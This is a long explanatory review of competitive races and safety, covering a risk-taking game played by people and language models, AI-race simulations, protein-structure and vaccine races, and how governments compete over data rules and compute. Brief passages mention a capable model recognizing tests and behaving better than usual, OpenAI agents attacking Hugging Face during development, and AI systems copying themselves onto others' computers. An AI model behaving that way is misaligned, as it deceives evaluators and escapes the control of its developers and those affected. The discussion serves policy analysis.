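The large prize makes it tempting to be slightly less careful than a rival, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4 points. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe choice in nine brings only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the player can expect about 99 points, while the rival gets 8.6. But if both players in that group always choose Unsafe, each can expect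 only about 7 points.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round on. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two predictions. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected participants' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% of the time in the 90% group.

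Members of the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, so people may take more risks when the danger is very low. But this group played months after the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

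### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. These exploratory findings are weaker evidence, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance. They estimated how different circumstances changed the odds that a player would choose Unsafe. A coefficient of b multiplies those odds by eᵇ.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Odds of choosing Unsafe | p-value |
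|---|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round and the player chose Safe | 0.607 | 1.8 times as high | 0.002 |
| The player is one step further ahead, after both chose Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 times as high | 0.048 |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 1.2 times as high | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 65% chance of doing so after the rival chose Unsafe. At least in this game, people partly copied their rivals' caution as well as their carelessness, even though a single Unsafe choice could win the race against a careful rival.

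Copying is the better supported of the two main findings, but it isn't certain. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. In that analysis, the coefficient for copying fell to 0.282, and its p-value was 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, being a step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. But if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being further behind slightly lowers the estimated chance of choosing Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis, which assumes that position always has the same effect, that effect is not significant. Together, all the circumstances in the analysis explain only a small part of people's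 choices.

The experiment can't show that competition made people less careful, because every player had a rival. It also left out shared risk, because a careless player could lose only their own earnings. People might take more care if they could hurt others, or less if others shared the losses.

### Language models in the same race

If companies or governments take strategic advice from AI models, how those models tend to behave in a race could matter. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The researchers compared 60 sequences of choices from each model with sequences from 340 of the human players.

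In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. It ranged from 73% to 83% for three Google Gemini models.

The models also reacted very differently to the level of risk. The table shows Unsafe choices over whole races, except that the figures for people start from the second round. It also includes a prediction from evolutionary game theory, in which a simulated population gradually adopts whichever strategies earn the most.

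| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Claude Opus 5 behaved most like the calculating players assumed in theory, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People's choices were much less extreme than predicted, which is a reason for caution about the exact thresholds in theoretical race models.

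The models differed most clearly from people in how little their play varied. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into 11 common patterns, and people used all 11. 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. If several rival companies relied on the same model for advice, they might all be careful or all be reckless.

The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. The researchers described the company's executive to the models at six levels of willingness to take risks, and going from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's caution in this game is therefore weak evidence of what it would advise an executive who asked for boldness. People's attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambles, had almost no connection with their choices.

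It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected earnings only 17%. The seven newer models may well do better. Some may also have chosen Safe because of the word itself, since developers train models to avoid harm.

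### Simulation exercises with experts

People playing for a few pounds may behave differently from people who know the field and imagine themselves running a company or a country. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. At least 39 of the sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

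Teams play the roles of the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among technologies, including safety. Teams can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent a lot of time telling governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. In the few games in which teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one of them usually broke the agreement in secret.

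Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. The three facilitators whose recollections they report had also helped design the game, and had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. A colleague who had run no sessions asked each facilitator to list their observations separately before they compared notes. This helps with faulty memory, but not with biases that all three share.

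Some of the findings also follow from the rules. The designers made companies pull ahead unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that they did. After an agreement, the facilitator asked each team in private whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given players the idea. A team that waited on the last turn could lose the game, and nobody would really die if it went ahead. Real companies have occasionally paused, so the games probably exaggerate how reluctant developers are to wait. Still, they suggest that knowing about the danger isn't enough to make people stop, since many of the players were already worried about AI.

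### A race to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to measure how much quality falls when scientists fear that someone else will publish first.

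Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They used features such as its type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They relied on this estimate instead of simply comparing crowded projects with quiet ones because scientists rarely know who else is working on a protein. More promising proteins attract more competitors. Those at the 90th percentile were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th.

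Promising proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower quality even without a race. To separate the two explanations, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups that aim to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have much less reason to worry about coming second. Any added difficulty should affect both kinds of team, so any extra loss of quality in the ordinary laboratories should come from competition.

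| Most promising structures compared with least promising | Time to complete | Quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | About 2.5 months less | 0.7 lower |
| Public mapping groups | About 2 months more | 0.3 lower |
| Difference, attributed to competition | Over 4 months less | 0.4 lower |

Competition made the work about 20% faster. If quality follows a bell curve, a loss of 0.4 standard deviations moves a structure from the 50th percentile to about the 34th.

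The comparison is convincing only if difficulty affects both kinds of team equally. That may not be quite true, because the public groups tended to work on smaller and less studied proteins, but accounting for protein size barely changed the result. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that asked scientists to imagine a project with a randomly assigned level of competition. Scientists who imagined a very competitive project expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

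A rough structure is often good enough to show what a protein does, and getting it four months earlier is useful. Designing a drug takes more precision, and about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures fell short of a common standard for drug design, though not all because of racing. Later teams made up most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments. These improvements have cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, by Hill and Stein's estimate, which is more than the first teams would have spent by taking more care.

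A fairly modest penalty for coming second was enough to make scientists rush and do lower-quality work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations than the winners and were less likely to publish in top journals.

### The race for a COVID-19 vaccine

One of these races was to describe the structure of the protein on the surface of the virus that causes COVID-19. Hill and Stein note that the first paper to do so received over 10,000 citations in five years. Vaccine makers were racing at the same time, for much more money. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 11, 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

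Much of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel:

- Moderna began testing its vaccine in people in March 2020, while animal studies were still going on.
- Pfizer and BioNTech combined the second and third phases of human testing in one trial.
- Companies manufactured doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked.
- European regulators began reviewing data before the companies had finished their trials.

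Making vaccine doses before trials finish is a financial risk, because the company has to throw them away if the vaccine fails. Governments took on much of that risk. The US government paid several companies to develop and manufacture vaccines, and in July 2020 it promised Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses. It would pay only if the FDA authorized the vaccine, so the two companies still had to run trials to get the money.

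The most important safety checks remained in place. About 44,000 people took part in Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial and about 30,000 in Moderna's, and half of each group received a placebo. Independent boards monitored the results and could recommend stopping the trials. The FDA required a vaccine to be at least 50% effective. It also wanted at least half of the participants to be at least two months past their last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within that time. COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day by early December, so this wait did great harm.

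These checks sometimes made a competitor fall behind. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after a participant became seriously ill, while its rivals continued theirs. AstraZeneca's US trial did not resume for more than six weeks. But each company knew the others would face the same rules if something went wrong in their trials, so accepting a pause did not mean being the only careful competitor.

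Speed still caused mistakes. In early 2021, a contractor in Baltimore ruined about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine by contaminating them with an ingredient from another company's vaccine. Quality checks caught the problem before the doses left the factory. The trials were also too small to reveal very rare side effects. In April 2021, US officials paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual blood-clotting disorder among the nearly seven million people who had received it.

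Not every country kept the same checks. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the main trial had begun. Later results were good, but officials could not have known they would be. The desire to be first was just as strong elsewhere, but regulators there insisted on seeing the evidence.

### Which conditions made racing safer, and whether AI has them

Two races are too few to prove why one went better than the other. They also differed in many ways, including how much public money and attention they received. Still, four conditions seem to explain much of the difference in outcome.

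| Condition | Protein structures | COVID-19 vaccines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can observe quality | Yes, mostly after publication | Yes, through trials before release | Capability fairly well, safety poorly |
| An independent gate before release | Weak | Strong in most countries | Weak, especially for internal use |
| Rewards for runners-up | Large | Large | Large now, but perhaps not later |
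| Containable harm | Yes | Mostly | For ordinary faults, but perhaps not for loss of control |

Scientists rushed their work on protein structures even though anyone could look up the structures' quality scores, because being first mattered more to their careers. Vaccine makers, by contrast, had to show good results before they could sell anything. AI customers can quickly tell whether a model writes better code, but not whether it would misbehave in a rare and dangerous situation. Unlike a vaccine, a capable model may also recognize a test and behave better than usual. Even METR, with access to private evidence, could not confidently rule out serious problems with Anthropic's models.

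Rewards for runners-up reduce the pressure to rush, but they don't remove it. Moderna's vaccine won authorization a week after Pfizer's and still brought in over $17 billion in 2021, because the world needed more doses than any company could make. AI currently has room for several successful companies too, though it may not if AI takes over AI research. Even now, relying on that room to prevent rushing would be risky, since a 21% loss of citations was enough to make scientists in the protein race cut corners.

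Independent approval before release probably made the biggest difference in the vaccine race, and it is the condition that governments could most easily create for AI. In the United States, no agency has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. Outside evaluators have more access than before, but companies invited them in and set many of the terms. AI models would also need approval at an earlier stage than vaccines did. A vaccine in storage harms nobody, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during development. Regulators would therefore need to check models before companies used them internally, as Amodei has proposed.

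The FDA could also rely on decades of experience with vaccine trials, so it knew roughly what to measure and how long side effects took to appear. AI regulators don't yet have tests that good, so an approval requirement might let dangerous models through or hold back safe ones. Governments could copy another part of the vaccine race by paying for safety work during development, with evaluators and secure computers ready before a model is finished. This would remove some of the delay that makes developers want to skip tests. It would not help with problems that take time to appear, which still require a waiting period.

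Containable harm is the hardest condition to meet. Scientists could redo a poor protein structure, and officials could stop giving people a vaccine once they saw a problem. Developers can fix or withdraw a closed model that gives bad medical advice. But they can't recall an open-weight model that criminals have downloaded, and they might be unable to stop a system that had copied itself onto other people's computers. Vaccine regulators could accept that their trials would miss some rare side effects because they expected to catch them later. With the most dangerous AI systems, regulators might not be able to correct what they missed, so these systems would need better tests before use than vaccines do, but the current tests are much worse.

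## How governments compare and compete over data rules

Governments that want to attract AI developers can require less of them, for example by relaxing their data governance, the rules on the data that companies may collect, use to train AI, share and move across borders. Russia similarly approved a COVID-19 vaccine early by requiring less evidence than other countries did. Looser data rules make training cheaper and less legally risky, but give less protection to privacy, authors' income and national security.

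### Why a government might loosen its rules

Biga (2026) argues in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, that no rule can give both developers and authors as much as possible, because easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for the people who own it. He warns that countries with strict rules may lose the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. He adds that authors keep some protection even if training is free, because copyright still applies to what an AI system produces. But this protection helps only authors whose work reappears in a recognizable form, so an illustrator who loses commissions to a model trained on thousands of illustrators would probably get nothing.

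Strict rules are also hard to enforce because developers can train a model in one country and sell it in another. A country with strict rules can therefore lose the investment without protecting its authors. In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there. Getty lost its remaining argument about copyright infringement in the High Court in 2025 and appealed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

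EU lawmakers tried to close this gap in the AI Act. Anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. The act's preamble applies this duty wherever the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage from weaker rules abroad.

### Five sets of rules in late 2026

| | Copyrighted works | Personal data | Transfers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
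| EU | Training generally allowed unless the owner opts out | Developers need a legal basis, such as a "legitimate interest" | Free to approved countries, otherwise with safeguards |
| UK | Exception only for noncommercial research | Close to EU law | Close to EU law, with a slightly looser test |
| Japan | Training allowed, with no general opt-out | Consent needed for sensitive data and most sharing | Consent, an approved country or equivalent safeguards |
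| US | Courts decide case by case | No general federal law, but many state laws | Mostly free, with limits on sensitive data going to rivals |
| China | Developers must not infringe copyright | Consent or another legal ground | Government review of large or important transfers |

A 2019 EU directive lets people copy copyrighted works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the EU's top court that this exception generally covers the training of language models (Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026)). KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) describes two limits in his advice: developers may not take works from pirate sites or get around technical barriers, and copyright owners can opt out in a machine-readable form.

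Advocate General Szpunar's advice doesn't bind the judges, and they may not settle the question. He found no evidence that Google had trained its Gemini models on articles by the Hungarian publisher suing it, so he thought the court should decline to rule on training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional.

American judges decide whether copying is "fair use" by weighing its purpose, the type of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, but one of the judges said such copying would often be illegal because a model's output could flood the market for the originals. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had obtained pirated books. In September 2026,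 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had copied legal summaries to train a competing search tool, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The appeals judges distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the question of when training generative AI is fair use remains open.

Since 2019, Japanese law has allowed copying for data analysis, including commercial AI training, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* (2024), Susan Ariel Aaronson, who studies trade and data governance at George Washington University, gives Japan and Singapore as examples of governments that permitted scraping because they were determined to encourage AI. Yet the leading developers are still American, although their legal position is less certain than it would be in Japan. Capital, chips and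 skilled researchers evidently affect where companies build frontier models more than copyright law does.

**Personal data.** A developer can't realistically ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent. In the EU, companies therefore often claim a legitimate interest in training, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to weigh against people's rights. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules proposed in November 2025, would state explicitly that developers can claim this interest, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

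The package's data rules are not yet law. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but member governments did not agree on a position on the data rules until October. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and then the two sides must negotiate. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the governments' version would let people object to the use of their data. The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation".

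Japan may also loosen its law. In 2023, its privacy regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without consent. But in January 2026, the regulator published a plan to drop the consent requirement for sharing data used only for statistics, which includes some AI development. China's rules for public AI services require lawful data sources, respect for copyright, and consent or another legal ground for using personal data. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

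The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, meaning essentially equivalent to its own. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) reports that the EU had approved only fifteen by 2024. Companies in other countries usually need special contracts to receive the data. Under Britain's 2025 data law, protection abroad must be "not materially lower" than Britain's own, which gives ministers slightly more room to approve transfers.

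The United States long argued for free data flows but now restricts some of its own. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits transactions that would give China, Russia and several other countries access to sensitive data in bulk, such as health or financial records on more than 10,000 Americans. In China, a company needs a government security review before sending the personal data of more than a million people abroad in a year, or before sending abroad anything the government considers "important data".

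### How governments compare notes

Officials exchange information about these rules in several forums, but they rarely change a law as a result.

| Forum | What members exchange | Who takes part | Effect on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD databases and country reviews | Descriptions and assessments of national policies | More than 60 countries and the EU | Shared definitions and principles |
| G7 work on "data free flow with trust" | Obstacles to data transfers and ways to protect data | G7 governments and the EU, with outside experts | No binding rule |
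| Meetings of privacy regulators | Legal interpretations and experience from investigations | The G7's regulators, and over 100 authorities in a global group | New guidance |
| AI summit working groups | Plans for sharing data, tools and expertise | Governments, companies and researchers | Voluntary commitments |

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, has the clearest record of influence. Trade agreements, including a Pacific pact among 11 countries, incorporated its early principles on data flows. EU negotiators also rewrote the AI Act's definition of an AI system to bring it close to the OECD's. Laws that share a definition are easier to compare, but they can still differ in strictness.

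In 2019, Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust", in which governments let data leave their countries if they trust the protection it gets elsewhere. The G7 later set up a permanent program at the OECD, where officials and outside experts study practical problems such as conflicting transfer rules. A related OECD declaration in 2022 described when governments may demand personal data from companies. It mostly set out safeguards the signatories said they already had, so it gave them little reason to change their laws.

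Privacy regulators work together on more practical problems because they often investigate the same companies. In August 2023, twelve of them jointly told social media companies to protect public profiles from scraping. After talks with some of the companies, sixteen regulators issued further advice in October 2024, which also covered companies' use of personal data to train AI. Within the EU, Ireland's regulator asked its counterparts for a common view on training with personal data. In December 2024, they concluded that legitimate interest could be a valid legal basis if the data was necessary and people's rights did not outweigh the company's interest. The proposed Omnibus would put a similar principle into law, which is the closest link here between regulators' discussions and a change in training rules.

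Summit working groups have produced fewer rules that courts could enforce. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 had seven working groups, including one on access to AI resources such as data, but their results were voluntary.

About 90 members of the World Trade Organization have tried to negotiate firmer rules on data. Their July 2024 text included language on personal data but no binding promise to let data flow across borders, and it didn't mention AI. Aaronson notes that the United States and China took part without pushing for a deal. Both wanted to remain free to set their own rules, and many officials seemed more concerned about competitiveness than about the slow negotiation.

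### When Britain tried to match looser rules

A government learns from another when it sees what a rule does there and changes its mind about the rule's effects. It undercuts another when it loosens a rule to draw business away while still thinking the rule does some good. A government can have both motives for the same announcement, as in Britain's attempts to change its copyright law.

In June 2022, the British government announced that it would let anyone copy works for text and data mining, including for profit. As one of its reasons, it said that copyright exceptions in the EU, Japan and Singapore encouraged AI companies to locate there. It added that American law might also allow such copying. The British plan went further than EU law because it would not have let copyright owners opt out.

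Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected, and ministers dropped the plan in early 2023. In December 2024, the government tried again with an opt-out similar to the EU's, arguing that uncertainty about the law was discouraging developers from training models in Britain. Paul McCartney and Elton John were among the opponents. On March 18, 2026, the government said this was no longer its preferred option, but it had still not announced an alternative when the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to a minister in October (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)).

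Looser rules abroad twice led Britain to consider relaxing its copyright law, but they weren't enough to get the change through. Rights holders are well organized, and some are famous. People whose photographs and posts end up in training data are less likely to resist, because each loses little and few know about it. Competitive pressure may therefore weaken privacy rules more easily than copyright.

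Campaigners for stricter rules use foreign examples too. In July 2026, British publishers cited Anthropic's settlement when they urged ministers to make AI companies pay for licenses (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*). The comparison was imperfect, since the settlement concerned pirated copies and the judge had ruled that the training itself was fair use. In August, the government promised to look at best practice on disclosing training data in its reply to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*. The EU already requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train on.

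Australia may be the next test of whether governments undercut each other's data rules. Its government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025, but a year later, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) described a leaked plan for an opt-out system. A leak is weak evidence of undercutting unless it also shows that ministers were responding to other countries' rules.

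### How European privacy rules spread to Japan

Japanese companies wanted to receive personal data from Europe without a special contract for every transfer, which was possible only if the EU judged Japan's data protection adequate. Japan had already created an independent privacy regulator in 2016. During the talks with the EU, Japan added binding rules for data from Europe. For example, companies had to treat a European's sexual orientation or union membership as sensitive information, and had to give Europeans rights over data the companies planned to delete within six months, which Japan's own law did not cover.

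The EU and Japan approved each other's data protections in January 2019. The following year, Japan's parliament removed the exception for data deleted within six months, extending to Japanese people a protection that had applied only to data from Europe. Japan may have had its own reasons for that change, since even briefly stored data can leak, but the earlier rules for European data resulted directly from the negotiations.

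A strict rule can spread to other countries when a large market makes access depend on it. The need to keep that access then limits how far a country can loosen its rules. In December 2025, the EU renewed its approval of Britain's privacy law until 2031, but it can withdraw approval if protection falls too far. The EU has no similar approval process for copyright law, so Britain could adopt Japan's copyright exception for AI training without losing the right to receive European data.

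Countries may also copy only part of a strict rule. India's 2023 data protection law builds on the GDPR, but Aaronson points out that it allows transfers to every country except those the government puts on a restricted list. It also exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, which makes it much easier to scrape social media for training data. India has delayed the law's main duties until 2027.

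### Telling a race to the bottom from a correction

When two countries loosen the same rule, they may be undercutting each other or correcting a bad rule. In an invented example, loosening costs each country's authors 6, and a country that loosens alone also takes investment worth 5 from the other. Which of the two is happening depends on how much the change saves developers at home.

| Outcome for one country | Developers save 3 | Developers save 8 |
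|---|---|---|
| Neither loosens | 0 | 0 |
| It loosens alone | 2 | 7 |
| Only the other loosens | −5 | −5 |
| Both loosen | −3 | 2 |

In both cases, each country does better by loosening its rule, whatever the other does. If developers save 3, the result is a race to the bottom that leaves both countries worse off than if they had kept the rule. Both end up better off if developers save 8, which means the old rule was a bad one. An observer who knew only that both countries had loosened their rules couldn't tell which had happened.

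The most useful evidence would therefore show what the rule protected and what was lost because of it. For copyright, researchers could measure licensing income and new training projects before and after a change, and compare the results with similar countries that kept their rules. For privacy, they could count how many people managed to object and test whether models revealed personal details. They could also track where developers went. If few moved after Japan loosened its law, the 5 in the table is too high and governments have less reason to fear keeping their protections.

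A government's stated reasons for changing a rule are weaker evidence, but they can still help show whether it is correcting a mistake or undercutting rivals. The government is more likely to be correcting a mistake if it can show that the rule failed at home, and if it would make the change even if no rival had looser rules. It is more likely to be undercutting rivals if it talks mainly about investment and does not estimate what people will lose.

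China's March 2024 changes to its rules on transferring data abroad look mostly like a correction. Companies had struggled to comply because the government had not clearly defined "important data", and EU officials had warned that the confusion could drive away investment. China then lifted the transfer requirements for data generated by activities such as trade and transport, provided it contained no personal information or important data. This reduced paperwork with little loss of privacy. But it only partly fixed the problem, because some foreign companies still couldn't tell what counted as important data.

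The EU's Omnibus is harder to classify. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). His emphasis on competitiveness suggests pressure from abroad played a part. But companies already rely on legitimate interest, so confirming that they may do so would partly clarify an uncertain rule. The governments also rejected a Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, which the EU's privacy authorities had opposed. Governments interested only in attracting developers would probably have accepted the proposal.

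### Whether favoring domestic companies damages trade and trust

Aaronson worries more about rules that favor a country's own companies than about rules that are too loose. She calls this AI nationalism and compares it to the "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies of the Great Depression, when governments protected jobs at home at other countries' expense. Her argument includes chip controls and subsidized computing, but data rules can have a similar effect.

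Requiring companies to store data locally can strengthen the large American cloud companies that the rule was supposed to restrain. These companies can spread the cost of extra data centers over many customers, while a small foreign competitor may have to leave the market. Shared pools of data can also exclude foreigners. Japan says its pools are open to foreign companies, but the EU designed its own to exchange data among European organizations. Thierry Breton, a senior EU official, said in 2020 that European companies should have priority in using European data.

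Aaronson expects several harms. Models trained on data from fewer countries may be less accurate about the rest of the world. Companies protected from foreign rivals may innovate less, though she acknowledges that research on this is mixed. Poorer countries may have to buy AI from the same rich countries that restrict the data and computing power needed to build it. Governments that feel shut out may then be less willing to cooperate on other matters, including AI safety.

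The main reply is that countries have legitimate reasons to differ. Europeans may value privacy more than Americans do, and a country with a large music industry has more to lose if AI companies can train on songs without paying. Trade agreements recognize this by allowing exceptions for privacy, public health, national security and other goals. Aaronson accepts that many data rules distort trade unintentionally. For example, the EU's disclosure rules for high-risk AI may seem aimed at foreigners because most of the developers they affect are American or Chinese.

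A practical test of whether a data rule is protectionist is whether foreign companies that take the same precautions as domestic ones get the same treatment. The GDPR mostly passes this test, because it applies to European companies too and any country can seek approval to receive personal data from the EU. A data pool that excludes foreign companies regardless of their safeguards fails it.

The American rule on bulk data is a harder case, because it treats companies differently according to their ties to particular countries. Its defenders can argue that a Chinese company's promises are not enough if China's government can force the company to hand over data. Aaronson doubts that such rules deter adversaries, who can buy or steal data elsewhere and combine it. She would prefer a law that stopped all companies from selling data for purposes they did not state when they collected it. That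 would also protect Americans from domestic data brokers, but it would not stop a hostile government from demanding legally collected data from a company. The United States could reasonably adopt both, and a general privacy law would make it easier to believe that its limits on China are about security.

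## How governments compare and contest access to compute

Compute is much easier for governments to control than data. Anyone can copy a dataset and take it abroad, whereas a chip sits in one place, does one job at a time and uses a lot of electricity. Governments can therefore count chips, subsidize their use by the hour, and stop them at the border. A few companies also dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. All three rely on American technology, so the US government can restrict what they sell to other countries.

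Governments compete by acquiring compute and by denying it to rivals. A common reason for acquiring it, given in the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, is that countries with excellent computing infrastructure will "shape the future of AI, not just consume it."

### From buying a machine to sharing out its time

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and small companies free time on public supercomputers, which the government pays universities to host. The government spent £36 million to make Cambridge's computing center six times as powerful with AMD chips, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). The new machine, Zenith, entered service in August 2026. AIRR users share it with other national research projects and the university, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith quickstart*.

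Applicants request computing time in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours, but no cash, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a notice from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency. They have three months to use the time, which is enough to run four or five chips nonstop. Small companies developing a product can get 20,000 GPU-hours, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

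ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* advertised awards of up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running 160 chips for a year. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours on similar chips to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. The largest of these British awards would cover about half of that training run, not counting the experiments that came before it.

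The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives users free computing time, had supported 414 projects at 43 universities, according to an official evaluation cited in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). About two-fifths of users said it had led to new innovations, products or services. Users have a reason to praise a free service, so rising demand is better evidence of the program's value. AIRR had enough capacity at first, but it began to look too small once the government also offered time to start-ups it invests in.

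Other governments run their programs differently.

| Program | What it offers | Who can use it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Time on computers that federal agencies and companies own | US researchers, educators and students | Free |
| EU AI factories | 19 sites in 16 countries | Researchers, companies and public bodies, with free support for small companies | Free for AI research and development |
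| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 GPUs that private companies own | Start-ups, small companies, researchers, students and government bodies | Advertised at ₹65 (about $0.70) per GPU-hour |
| UK AIRR | 6,472 chips in April 2026, before Zenith | UK researchers and companies | Free |

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is mainly a broker of computing access. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it with more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to coordinate the program, but the center will not acquire computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research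 Resource*. The government can therefore help many researchers at low cost, but it depends on companies that could later keep their chips for paying customers. GovExec (2026) describes the program as becoming a permanent part of the NSF's work, and MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill to establish it in law.

The EU buys supercomputers. National governments match its contributions, and the AI factories are a €2.6 billion investment, according to slides from EuroHPC JU, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. Small companies can get trial access within two working days, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI.

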